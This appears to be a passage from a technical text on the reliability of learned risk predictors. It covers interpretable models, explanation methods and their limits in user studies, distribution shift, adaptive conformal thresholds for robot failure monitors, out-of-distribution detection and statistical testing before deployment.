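Here p is the probability of death and b is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one measurement, such as age, and each fⱼₖ covers a pair of measurements that affect risk jointly. The pneumonia model has 46 single terms and 10 pairs, and an algorithm learns their shapes from the data. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the other terms add nothing, the total is −0.85, a risk of 30%.

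On 4,352 test patients, this readable model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two unreadable methods that combine many decision trees. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model roughly matched the network.

The curves showed the asthma fault again, along with two the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate curve showed that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that it was assumed to be normal.

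A doctor can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the records don't show how much to raise it, so the doctor has to choose a number based on other evidence. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might not help, because part of the effect could shift to wheezing, which is also in the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, not causes, and that adding or removing other measurements would change some of them.

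Safety engineers can question each link in a Bayesian network such as SINADRA's before the system has any data. If such a network predicted patient deaths, they could add treatment as a variable between asthma and death. The model would then need a figure for asthmatic patients outside intensive care, so somebody would have to notice that the records lack one.

### Explanations for deep networks

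A deep network can have millions of internal settings, and few of them mean anything on their own. Researchers therefore apply separate methods after training to explain its behaviour. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that affect the output most. The simplest kind measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. A concept test measures how strongly the output depends on a feature that the user specifies, such as stripes. Engineers can also use probes, the small models that detect failures from a robot's activations, to check whether a network represents a fact such as the road being wet. A positive result shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

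Influence functions trace behaviour back to training examples. They estimate how a chosen output f would change if one training example z had slightly more weight:

influence of z = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

∇ℓ(z) describes how the error on example z changes as each internal setting changes, and ∇f describes the same for the chosen output. H describes the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the settings would move. Engineers can use this formula to estimate the effect of removing each of 150 examples without retraining the network 150 times.

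*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) applies this to robots that learn from human demonstrations, using a method first published as *CUPID* (2025). The robot attempts its task repeatedly, and each attempt counts as +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the robot more likely to take the actions seen in failed attempts. Engineers can then remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrain the robot.

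In one experiment, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background. When Agia tested the robot in front of white, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the upper book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. After Agia used the influence scores to rebalance the demonstrations, the retrained robot succeeded in 84%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although with 25 attempts each figure could easily be off by 15 points.

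A competing method trained a classifier to distinguish moments in failed attempts from moments in successful ones, much as a learned risk predictor does. It appeared to attribute the failure to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, but the background had caused the wrong pull.

In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Most demonstrations involved sliding the bin, and some involved picking it up first. Agia then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the robot failed every time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate to 84–88%.

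These experiments examined the nominal function. Engineers could apply the same formula to a risk predictor by choosing its score as the output f, but Agia didn't test this. The method can trace a failure only after the robot has failed, and the calculation takes about as much compute as training. It scores demonstrations one at a time and doesn't account for how they interact. Its output is only a ranking of demonstrations, so a person still has to notice that the worst ones share a white background.

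### Tests with planted faults

An engineer inspecting a finished predictor usually doesn't know which fault to look for, unlike the experimenters, who had planned the white background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help when the fault isn't known in advance.

Researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked the images of one class with an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to that class. A sound network switched fewer than 10%.

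Saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was present, for both the faulty networks and the sound ones. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated images score below 0.1. On the dog photographs, the simplest kind of map scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. Three other kinds scored between 0.02 and 0.07 higher for the faulty network. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, between 0.09 and 0.21, but an engineer who sees a brightly marked tag still can't conclude that the network depends on it. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

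Concept tests produced fewer false alarms. They could detect the tag and the stripes, but only if the user already suspected them and tested for them specifically. They were less reliable at detecting the blur.

An engineer who doesn't know the cue may have only ordinary images to look at. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that explanations of such images do not reveal the fault, but their numbers are less clear-cut. On ordinary hand X-rays, three of the four kinds of map were only weakly similar between the sound and faulty networks (0.35 to 0.39), so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also evaluates explanations on planted cues, argues that some methods may detect unknown ones. However, an engineer normally has one network and no sound version to compare it with. Two sound networks trained separately might also produce different maps.

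Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". Some participants received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
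|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the maps and concept tests made people somewhat less willing to recommend the faulty network, but the median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale. The median fell to 2 only when participants had both a warning and a concept test. Showing people the influential training examples made no difference to how they rated the two networks.

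### Explanations in front of clinicians

A clinician who uses a risk score has to judge one prediction at a time, often knowing little about how the model works. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. According to Miliard, in *JAMA research*, the clinicians assessed two cases alone and then six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas the model had used.

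Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bone, which shows a patient's age, rather than the lungs. Some clinicians who were shown this heatmap still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

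More recent research gives little reason to revise this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when saliency maps were added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people who were not medical experts preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change to change the prediction. They found these clearer and trusted them more, but extra trust does harm when the prediction is wrong.

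Favourable results can also come from tests that leave out wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice. An explanation that only made people agree with the advice more often would also have shown a benefit in that test.

If clinicians can't recognise a bad prediction, the system could hide it from them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for similar patients. Wrong predictions reduced the share of correct treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. When the system withheld them and told clinicians to decide for themselves, accuracy partly recovered. But clinicians then left patients who needed treatment untreated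 more often than they did with no model, perhaps because they took a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong.

### Readable models and raw images

These results favour using a readable model from the start where the stakes are high. The pneumonia model shows its actual calculation, whereas a saliency map is a separate estimate of what a network does and can itself be wrong. Using a readable model also caused no measurable loss of accuracy on that dataset. On the project's other dataset, choosing logistic regression over the neural network lowered AUROC by 0.09, and a model that ranks patients less accurately also puts some of them at risk. Caruana and colleagues report no result for the additive model on that second dataset.

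The pneumonia data, however, consisted of measurements that doctors could already interpret. An additive model of a one-megapixel camera image would need a million curves, one for each pixel's brightness, and none of them would correspond to a pedestrian. Systems that use cameras or lidar therefore need deep networks for at least part of the task.

Engineers can limit how much of a predictor is unreadable. In an automated shuttle, a deep network could turn images into a list of road users with positions and speeds, and a readable model could rate the danger from that list. Engineers could then find an error like the school example by reading the second model. They would still have to test the first as a black box, and the second would lose anything the list leaves out, such as the direction of a pedestrian's gaze. With cameras, engineers mostly have to choose where the readable part can begin.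 For hospital data in tables, an unreadable model should be accepted only if it is clearly more accurate than a readable one.

### Finding one fault and ruling out the rest

The 1990s researchers found the asthma error only because one of their methods happened to produce a rule about it. That method produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk on the later model, suggests that the neural network had probably learned errors about those conditions too. If the researchers had fixed only the asthma error and used the network in the hospital, the other errors would have remained.

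Engineers who suspect a particular cue can test for it directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they added the tag to images and counted the changed answers. If adding a tag to 300 independent images changes no answers, the binomial limit gives 99% confidence that it would change at most about 1.5% of answers on similar images. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map, but it doesn't cover stripes, blur or any cue that nobody has thought of. In the asthma case, changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record would have shown that the score falls, but only someone who knew about the intensive care could have said that it shouldn't.

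Even readable models can be too large to check completely. Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, so they illustrated it with its predictions for three patients instead of examining every curve.

The pneumonia model has only 56 terms, so doctors can look at all of them, but they will tend to question only the ones that look wrong. The model's predicted risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues say the jump may be an artefact, or doctors may treat patients over 85 differently in a way that leads to more deaths. If the second explanation is right, treatment has distorted this curve as well. But doctors expect very old patients to be at high risk, so they would probably approve it.

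## When operating conditions change

Engineers measure a predictor's ranking and calibration, and set its error bounds, with data from particular conditions. Winter weather, new pedestrian habits, or a vehicle software update can then change those conditions. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers fitted or calibrated a predictor and those in which they use it. It can degrade one of the measured properties and leave the others intact, so engineers need to know which kind of shift they are facing.

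### Four kinds of change

Suppose the shuttle's risk score depends only on whether a pedestrian is facing the shuttle or looking away. The engineers calibrated it on 1,300 encounters (the numbers are invented). Of the 1,000 people facing the shuttle, 10 stepped out, so their score is 1%. Of the 300 looking away, 90 stepped out, so their score is 30%. The shuttle raises an alarm for everyone looking away, so it misses 10 of the 100 dangerous encounters, the most its conformal bound of 10% permits.

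The mix of inputs can change. After a campaign against looking at phones while walking, 1,200 of the next 1,300 people face the shuttle and 100 look away. Each group steps out as often as before, so the scores are still calibrated. But 12 of the 42 people who step out are now in the group that gets no alarm, so the miss rate rises to 29%. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, calls this change in inputs "data drift". Hospitals saw it with their sepsis alerts during COVID-19, when the mix of patients changed.

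The relationship between inputs and harm can also change, which is called concept drift. For example, pedestrians might learn that the shuttle always stops, so 5% of those facing it step out instead of 1%. Ranking, calibration and the bound all become less reliable, even though the people at the kerb look the same as before.

Harm can become rarer or more common. On a quieter route, 10 people step out for every 1,200 who don't, a tenth as many as before. Nine of the 10 are looking away, and the 1,200 are the same mix as in the original data. The AUROC and the miss rate stay the same, but calibration fails, and a score of 30% now corresponds to a risk of about 4%. Naveed and colleagues point out that, in practice, this kind of shift rarely occurs without others.

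The fourth possibility is that the monitored system changes. If an update to the camera software made the reported gaze direction random, pedestrians would be equally likely to get either score, whatever they were about to do.

| Change | AUROC | True risk at a score of 1% | True risk at a score of 30% | Miss rate (bound: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 1% | 30% | 10% |
| More people face the shuttle | 0.83 | 1% | 30% | 29% |
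| People facing it step out more often | 0.73 | 5% | 30% | 36% |
| Stepping out is ten times rarer | 0.86 | 0.1% | 4% | 10% |
| Reported gaze becomes random | 0.50 | 8% | 8% | 50% |

Naveed and colleagues note that true outcomes are often unavailable while a system runs, so engineers watch for changes in the inputs and predictions instead. In this example, that would not reveal people's new habit of stepping out in front of a shuttle that always stops, because the shuttle would still give 1,000 people a score of 1% and 300 people a score of 30%.

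### A robot monitor after a switch of task

Jadhav and colleagues measured how a real change affects a failure monitor, using 434 recorded runs of small robot arms controlled by four different vision-language-action models. For each test, they fitted a monitor on ten runs of one task and set its alarm threshold with five more. The monitor then scored further runs of that task, followed by runs of another task with no signal that the task had changed. Each task usually had its own fine-tuned version of the robot model. Switching tasks therefore usually also changed the network whose activations the monitor reads, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

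The monitor's AUROC averaged 0.62 before the switch and 0.536 afterwards, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both figures exclude the artefact of elapsed time. The drop varied widely between robot models. With one model, the AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.55. With another, it was 0.58 both before and after, so the monitor had little ranking ability even before the switch.

A new threshold would not have changed the order of the scores, so the researchers let part of the monitor keep learning. Their method, Streaming Failure Forecasting, leaves most of the monitor's network as it was and refits only the last layer, which multiplies each of 130 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. One of these inputs is the time elapsed. After each run, the system learns whether the robot succeeded and chooses the weights θ that minimise

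Σₖ (ρᵉ⁻ᵏ / nₖ) Σ (yₖ − θᵀz)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖² + δ‖θ‖²

The first sum covers every run k up to the latest, e, and the second covers the nₖ moments in run k at which the monitor produced a score. The inputs at each moment are z, and the score is θᵀz. The outcome yₖ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Dividing by nₖ gives short and long runs the same influence, and ρ, which is just below 1, slowly reduces the influence of older runs. The term with a, called the anchor, pulls the weights towards θ₀, their values before deployment. The last term has only a small effect.

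The anchor matters most when there are few outcomes. Suppose a monitor has a single weight, which started at 0.5, and the new runs all indicate 0.1. If a is 10 and we ignore ρ and δ, the weight after ten runs is (10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.5) / 20, or 0.3. After 90 runs it is 0.14. The monitor therefore begins as a copy of the old one and changes gradually as new evidence comes in. Each score takes about 2 milliseconds to compute on a small onboard computer, and the system doesn't have to store old runs.

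After the switch, the updated monitor had an average AUROC of 0.656 and outperformed the fixed one with all four robot models. It also outperformed a monitor that the researchers refitted from scratch on the new task's runs (0.613), even though they supplied that monitor with the exact time of the switch. A monitor retrained every 20 runs on all past runs scored 0.625.

A score of 0.656 still puts about one pair in three in the wrong order, and the improvement takes time. In the first ten runs after a switch, the updated and fixed monitors both scored 0.53, little better than chance. This is also when a new kind of failure is most likely to surprise the robot's operators. By runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor had reached 0.71, while the fixed one was at 0.51. Updating also makes the monitor worse when conditions stay the same. Before the switch, the updated monitor had an AUROC of 0.56, against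 0.62 for the fixed one, because a handful of new outcomes added more noise than information.

In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues dimmed the lights, recoloured objects, moved the camera and wore down the gripper. Updating the monitor improved its AUROC on four of five test suites, by 0.02 to 0.05. On the fifth, where the robot ran a model that the researchers had fine-tuned, updating made no clear difference (0.656 with updating, 0.663 without). Simpler methods sometimes did better. One measures how far the robot's activations lie from those of successful runs, and never learns from outcomes. Its AUROC was 0.805 on one suite, where the updated monitor's was 0.748, and 0.663 on another, where the updated monitor's was 0.736. Engineers cannot tell in advance from these results which method will suit their robot.

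The method also assumes that someone correctly records how each run ended. In the real recordings, hiding half of the outcomes lowered the AUROC by 0.06, about half the gain from updating. Reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered it by 0.036. Nobody has yet run the method on a live robot.

### A guarantee about false alarms only

Because the scores keep changing, a threshold set before deployment soon goes out of date. Jadhav and colleagues adjust theirs after every successful run:

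new threshold = old threshold + η × (A − α)

Here A is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm during the run and 0 if it did not, α is the desired false-alarm rate, and η is the step size. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The increases and decreases cancel out when one successful run in ten sets off an alarm.

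This rule, a form of adaptive conformal inference, comes with a bound that needs no exchangeability at all. The scores lie between 0 and 1. Once the threshold rises above 1, no score can exceed it, so it can only come down again, and once it drops below 0, every run sets off an alarm and pushes it back up. It therefore never moves by more than 1 + η in total. After N successes with F false alarms, it has moved by η(F − αN), so

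|F/N − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηN)

With η at 0.05, the right-hand side is 21/N. After 1,000 successful runs, the false-alarm rate must lie between 7.9% and 12.1%. After 100 runs it could be as high as 31%, and after 20 the bound does not restrict it.

Like other conformal bounds, this one limits only an average, in this case the false-alarm rate over the whole period. In the simulations, that overall rate was between 8% and 9% on every suite, but the rate was between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. The real robots had only five calibration runs, and setting a 10% threshold takes at least nine successful ones, so the experiment yielded no false-alarm rate for them.

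As with fixed thresholds calibrated on successful runs, the bound doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. In simulation, the updated monitor caught more failures than the fixed one, between 79% and 97% by the end of the run, depending on the suite, but many of its alarms came late. On the main suite, only 48% of failures set off an alarm within the time the quickest successful run would have taken, and even those alarms may come after the failure has happened, for example after a cup has fallen.

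Adjusting the threshold only after successful runs is essential. When the researchers adjusted it after every run, correct alarms raised it just as false ones did. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the share of failures that set off an alarm also fell, from 94% to 29%.

### Training on deliberately altered runs

Engineers can also prepare for a shift before it happens. Rajaprakash and colleagues placed distracting objects in the scene, reworded the robot's instructions, and had it attempt its tasks again. They used the new runs to train a probe like the one in *SAFE* and to set the probe's time-varying threshold. They then tested the probe under stronger changes, such as unfamiliar objects, clutter and different lighting.

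They reported the F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms:

F1 = 2C / (2C + F + M)

C is the number of failures the monitor caught, F the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. Averaged over nine threshold settings, the altered runs improved F1 in all four experiments:

| Experiment | Ordinary runs only | With altered runs | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
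| Simulation, π0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

On the real robot running the model π0, a rule that always predicts failure would have had an F1 of 0.73, far higher than either monitor's. The rule's F1 is 2f / (1 + f), where f is the share of runs that fail, so about 58% of runs failed. F1 doesn't count successful runs in which no alarm was raised, so it favours constant alarms when failures are common. The rule would be useless in practice because the robot would stop at the start of every run, but the comparison shows that this monitor missed a great many failures. Even at the setting that raised the most alarms, its F1 was 0.67.

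Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC", normally another name for the AUROC, but they calculate it differently. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, from one that never raises an alarm to one that always does. Their curve uses only the thresholds that the nine settings produce. If those thresholds give false-alarm rates between 0 and 0.5, a monitor that guesses at random gets an area of 0.125 instead of the usual 0.5, and if looser thresholds extend the range to 0.8, it gets 0.32. The rule that always predicts failure occupies a single point on the plot, so its area is zero.

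A value below 0.5 on this measure therefore does not mean the monitor is worse than guessing, and an increase does not prove that its ranking improved. For π0 on the real robot, the area rose from 0.26 to 0.38 when the researchers added altered runs. Some of this increase could have come from looser thresholds, which would also raise F1 in that setting. The results for π0-FAST are more convincing because the improved monitor also beat the rule that always predicts failure.

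Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating on altered runs does not restore the conformal guarantee. The guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a robot in a real kitchen will encounter changes that those runs did not include. The monitor also generally did worse when the researchers pooled every visual and language change they had devised than when they used only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

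### Measuring distance from the training data

A system can check whether its inputs still resemble the training data, instead of preparing for particular changes. SafeML, a group of statistical methods, does this by measuring the distance between the distributions of the two. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applied SafeML to a simulated convoy of vehicles whose cameras read speed-limit signs.

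They used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values in one sample must move to turn it into the other. For two equally large samples of single numbers, the calculation is to sort both and average the gaps:

W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

If three training pixels have brightness values of 100, 120 and 140, and three new pixels have values of 130, 150 and 170, the distance is 30. Whether 30 is large depends on how much such samples vary by chance, so the system also measures the distance for many random resamples. The p-value is the share of resamples that are at least as far from the training data as the new image is. If 4 in 1,000 are, the p-value is 0.004.

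Arshadizadeh and colleagues calculate a p-value for each colour channel (red, green and blue) and mark the image as unreliable if the smallest is 0.01 or less. They enter this result in a Bayesian network, along with the sign that the camera software recognised, the speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. If the network classifies the camera software as unreliable, the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control. Treating a doubtful sign reading as one piece of evidence about risk suits dynamic risk management better than raising a separate alarm would.

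The method needs training data and current inputs but no outcomes, so it can work from the first minute. However, three tests that each have a 1% false alarm rate can together wrongly flag up to 3% of ordinary images, or 18 a minute from a camera that takes ten images a second. Comparing only colour values also ignores where the colours are, so a mirror image of a road scene has the same distribution as the original, even though an arrow in it points the wrong way. No measure of distance between inputs can detect that pedestrians have learned to step out in front of the shuttle, because their appearance hasn't changed.

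### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

SafeML is one approach to out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should instead aim to stop wrong predictions, since a model can be right about an unusual input and wrong about a familiar one.

Their example is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and ships. It classifies 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. When the researchers brighten the images, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9% as they brighten them further. These figures do not mark the point at which an image stops belonging to the original distribution.

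Suppose engineers count even slightly brightened images as out-of-distribution and build a perfect detector for them. Given 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 slightly brightened ones, the detector accepts all of the first group and rejects all of the second, so its AUROC for out-of-distribution detection is 1. However, it rejects 804 correct answers along with 196 wrong ones, and it accepts 63 wrong answers on the ordinary images.

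Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by whether they reject the monitored model's errors, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and adds that even the training data usually contain examples the model gets wrong. A monitor that treats all training examples as safe will accept new cases like those. Guérin and colleagues found that removing the misclassified examples before fitting the monitors improved their performance.

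Researchers can easily measure errors in a laboratory, where they know the right answers. Those answers aren't available while a system is running, so its monitor must rely on indirect signs of error. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors, each using a different kind of sign, on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating domain. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third rejected detections when the network's activations fell outside the ranges seen in correct detections.

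The test used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were new to the network. The last column follows from the others:

| Monitor | Errors rejected (% of all images) | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
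| Activations | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors catch largely different errors and together reject about half of them. But the monitors also reject two-fifths of all images, and predictions on the remaining images are hardly more reliable than predictions on the full set. The monitor for unusual images removed 4.1 percentage points of error by rejecting 19.1% of the images, but rejecting the same number at random would have removed 3.9. Only the activation monitor clearly did better than random rejection. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

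Corrupting the images changed the results. With the heaviest visual noise, the runway network made errors on 82% of images, and the monitor for unusual images rejected every one of those errors. The activation monitor caught about one error in seventeen, presumably because the noise had disturbed the activations it relied on. With the lightest noise, the network was correct on 68% of images. The monitor for unusual images again rejected every error, but it also rejected nearly all of the correct results. Under moderate frosted blur, it missed 85% of the errors because this blur hardly changed the four properties it measured. A check for unusual inputs can therefore guard against gross faults such as a noisy or overexposed camera, but engineers can learn little from it about errors under ordinary conditions.

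*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific internal check. Researchers first establish which features the network relies on. During a landing, a monitor discards the network's answer if those features are missing from its activations, even when the image looks normal and the output appears confident. This could catch answers based on something other than the runway, but not a wrong distance estimate when all the right features are present.

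### Reweighting recorded failures

Once engineers know that the mix of inputs has changed, they can sometimes correct a conformal threshold without collecting new failures. Reweighted conformal prediction counts each recorded failure more or less heavily, depending on how common its conditions have become. The weight of a case with inputs x is

w(x) = (frequency of x now) / (frequency of x when the recordings were made)

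In the shuttle example, the number of people facing the shuttle rose from 1,000 to 1,200 in every 1,300, so their weight is 1.2. The number looking away fell from 300 to 100, so their weight is one third. With these weights, the 10 recorded dangerous encounters without an alarm count as 12, and the 90 with an alarm count as 30. The weighted miss rate is 12/42, or 29%, which is the true rate under the new conditions. The engineers can calculate it without waiting for anyone to step out, because the weights depend only on which way people face.

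To keep the miss rate at or below ε, they set the threshold τ as high as they can while satisfying

(total weight of recorded failures scoring below τ) + w(new case) ≤ ε × (total weight of all recorded failures + w(new case))

When every weight equals 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule. In the example, the threshold has to drop all the way from 30% to 1%, because those are the only two possible scores, and the shuttle raises an alarm for everyone.

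The correction works only if each kind of situation remains as dangerous as before. If people facing the shuttle have also begun to step out more often, the threshold will be wrong even though the weights are correct. Engineers must also estimate how often each kind of situation occurs, which is easy for two gaze directions but hard for camera images, because no two are alike. For conditions that never occurred in the recordings, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, so the correction cannot account for snow if the shuttle was calibrated without it.

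Large weights also reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 95 of 100 recorded failures happened in dry weather and 5 in rain, and the shuttle moves to a city where half of its failures would happen in rain. Each dry failure gets a weight of about 0.53 and each rainy one a weight of 10. By a common measure, (Σw)² / Σw², the weighted sample is worth only about 19 equally weighted cases. For a new encounter in the rain, the smallest miss rate that the formula can guarantee is 10/110, or 9%, compared with 1% without the shift. If the engineers require a miss rate of at most 5%, the shuttle must raise an alarm for every pedestrian it meets in the rain.

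### Thresholds that follow misses

Adaptive conformal inference needs no weights and no assumption about what has changed. Jadhav and colleagues used it to control false alarms, but the same argument works for misses. After each dangerous event, the system would apply

new threshold = old threshold − η × (M − ε)

where M is 1 if there was no alarm and 0 if there was one. A miss lowers the threshold, and each detected danger raises it slightly. After N dangerous events, the miss rate is again within (1 + η)/(ηN) of its target ε.

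This may be acceptable for a robot that drops sponges, but it is a poor safety measure for a shuttle, because the threshold comes down only after the shuttle has failed to warn of a danger. With a step size of 0.05, the system needs 420 dangerous events before the bound guarantees a miss rate within five percentage points of the target. A larger step size reduces this number but makes the threshold erratic. At a step size of 0.5 and a target of 5%, a single miss lowers the threshold by almost half of the scale, and the shuttle will then brake for nearly everyone until enough detected dangers have raised it again.

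### Testing for a rising error rate

An operator may prefer to leave the threshold alone and find out as soon as possible when the predictor no longer meets its bound. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every case doesn't work, because a test with a 1% chance of a false result, applied again and again, will eventually produce one. Sequential tests allow for continuous checking. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the miss rate is at most ε. The imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1, and after n dangerous encounters the stake is

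stake = Π (1 + λ(Mᵢ − ε))

Mᵢ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detected danger, and λ sets the size of the bets. If the chance of a miss never exceeds ε, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs. An operator who withdraws the predictor when the stake reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of doing so without cause.

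With ε at 5% and λ at 5, each miss multiplies the stake by 5.75 and each detected danger multiplies it by 0.75. If the miss rate has jumped to 30%, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 14 dangerous encounters. If the miss rate has only doubled to 10%, these bets are too large, and the stake tends to shrink. With λ at 1, the test can detect the doubling, typically after about 220 dangerous encounters. A single shuttle might take years to have that many, so operators would have to pool records across a fleet, which can delay the discovery of a problem that affects only one route.

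The same test can monitor false alarms, for which data accumulate much faster. Another variant needs no outcomes, because it tests whether the ranks of new scores among earlier ones still look random. It detects many changes sooner, but like SafeML it also reacts to harmless ones. It would also miss the new habit of stepping out, which left the scores unchanged.

Tests and thresholds that depend on observed outcomes lose some of the information they need once the system acts on its alarms. If the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb, nobody learns whether it needed to brake. Jadhav and colleagues simulated a robot that carried on after half of its alarms so that the monitor could learn from the results, and the monitor's AUROC changed by less than 0.02. A robot stacking cups can carry on after an alarm in this way, but it would be unsafe for a shuttle approaching a pedestrian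 to do so.

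## Testing a predictor before deployment

Engineers have to show that a predictor's errors are rare enough before a shuttle carries passengers, because after that a missed danger may hurt someone. This is hard mainly because dangerous events are rare, so ordinary test driving produces very few of them.

### What a test has to show

Engineers can test the claim that a predictor "misses less than 1% of dangers" only after defining its terms. For the shuttle, they might claim that on town roads in daylight, in dry weather or rain, the predictor raises an alarm at least two seconds before impact in more than 99% of encounters where the shuttle would hit a pedestrian if it followed its planned path. This version defines the operating domain, what counts as a danger, and how early the alarm must come. The engineers also have to state how common each condition is, because the overall miss rate is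 an average weighted by those frequencies.

That average can hide a condition in which the predictor fails, as with rain and dry weather, and a test may not include the condition at all. If 0.3% of dangerous encounters happen in fog, a test on 299 randomly chosen dangerous encounters has a 41% chance of including none in fog. Engineers who want the shuttle to run in fog therefore need separate evidence collected in fog.

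They also need to record failures in enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats a vehicle's safety monitor as a classifier that either allows a planned movement or intervenes, and counts each decision as one trial. Its invented example has 50,000 decisions from one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two misses. The miss rate, as defined here, counts only the decisions in which the monitor should have intervened. If there were 100 of those, the miss rate is 2%, with an upper limit of about 6% at 95% confidence, whereas dividing the two misses by all 50,000 decisions would give 0.004%.

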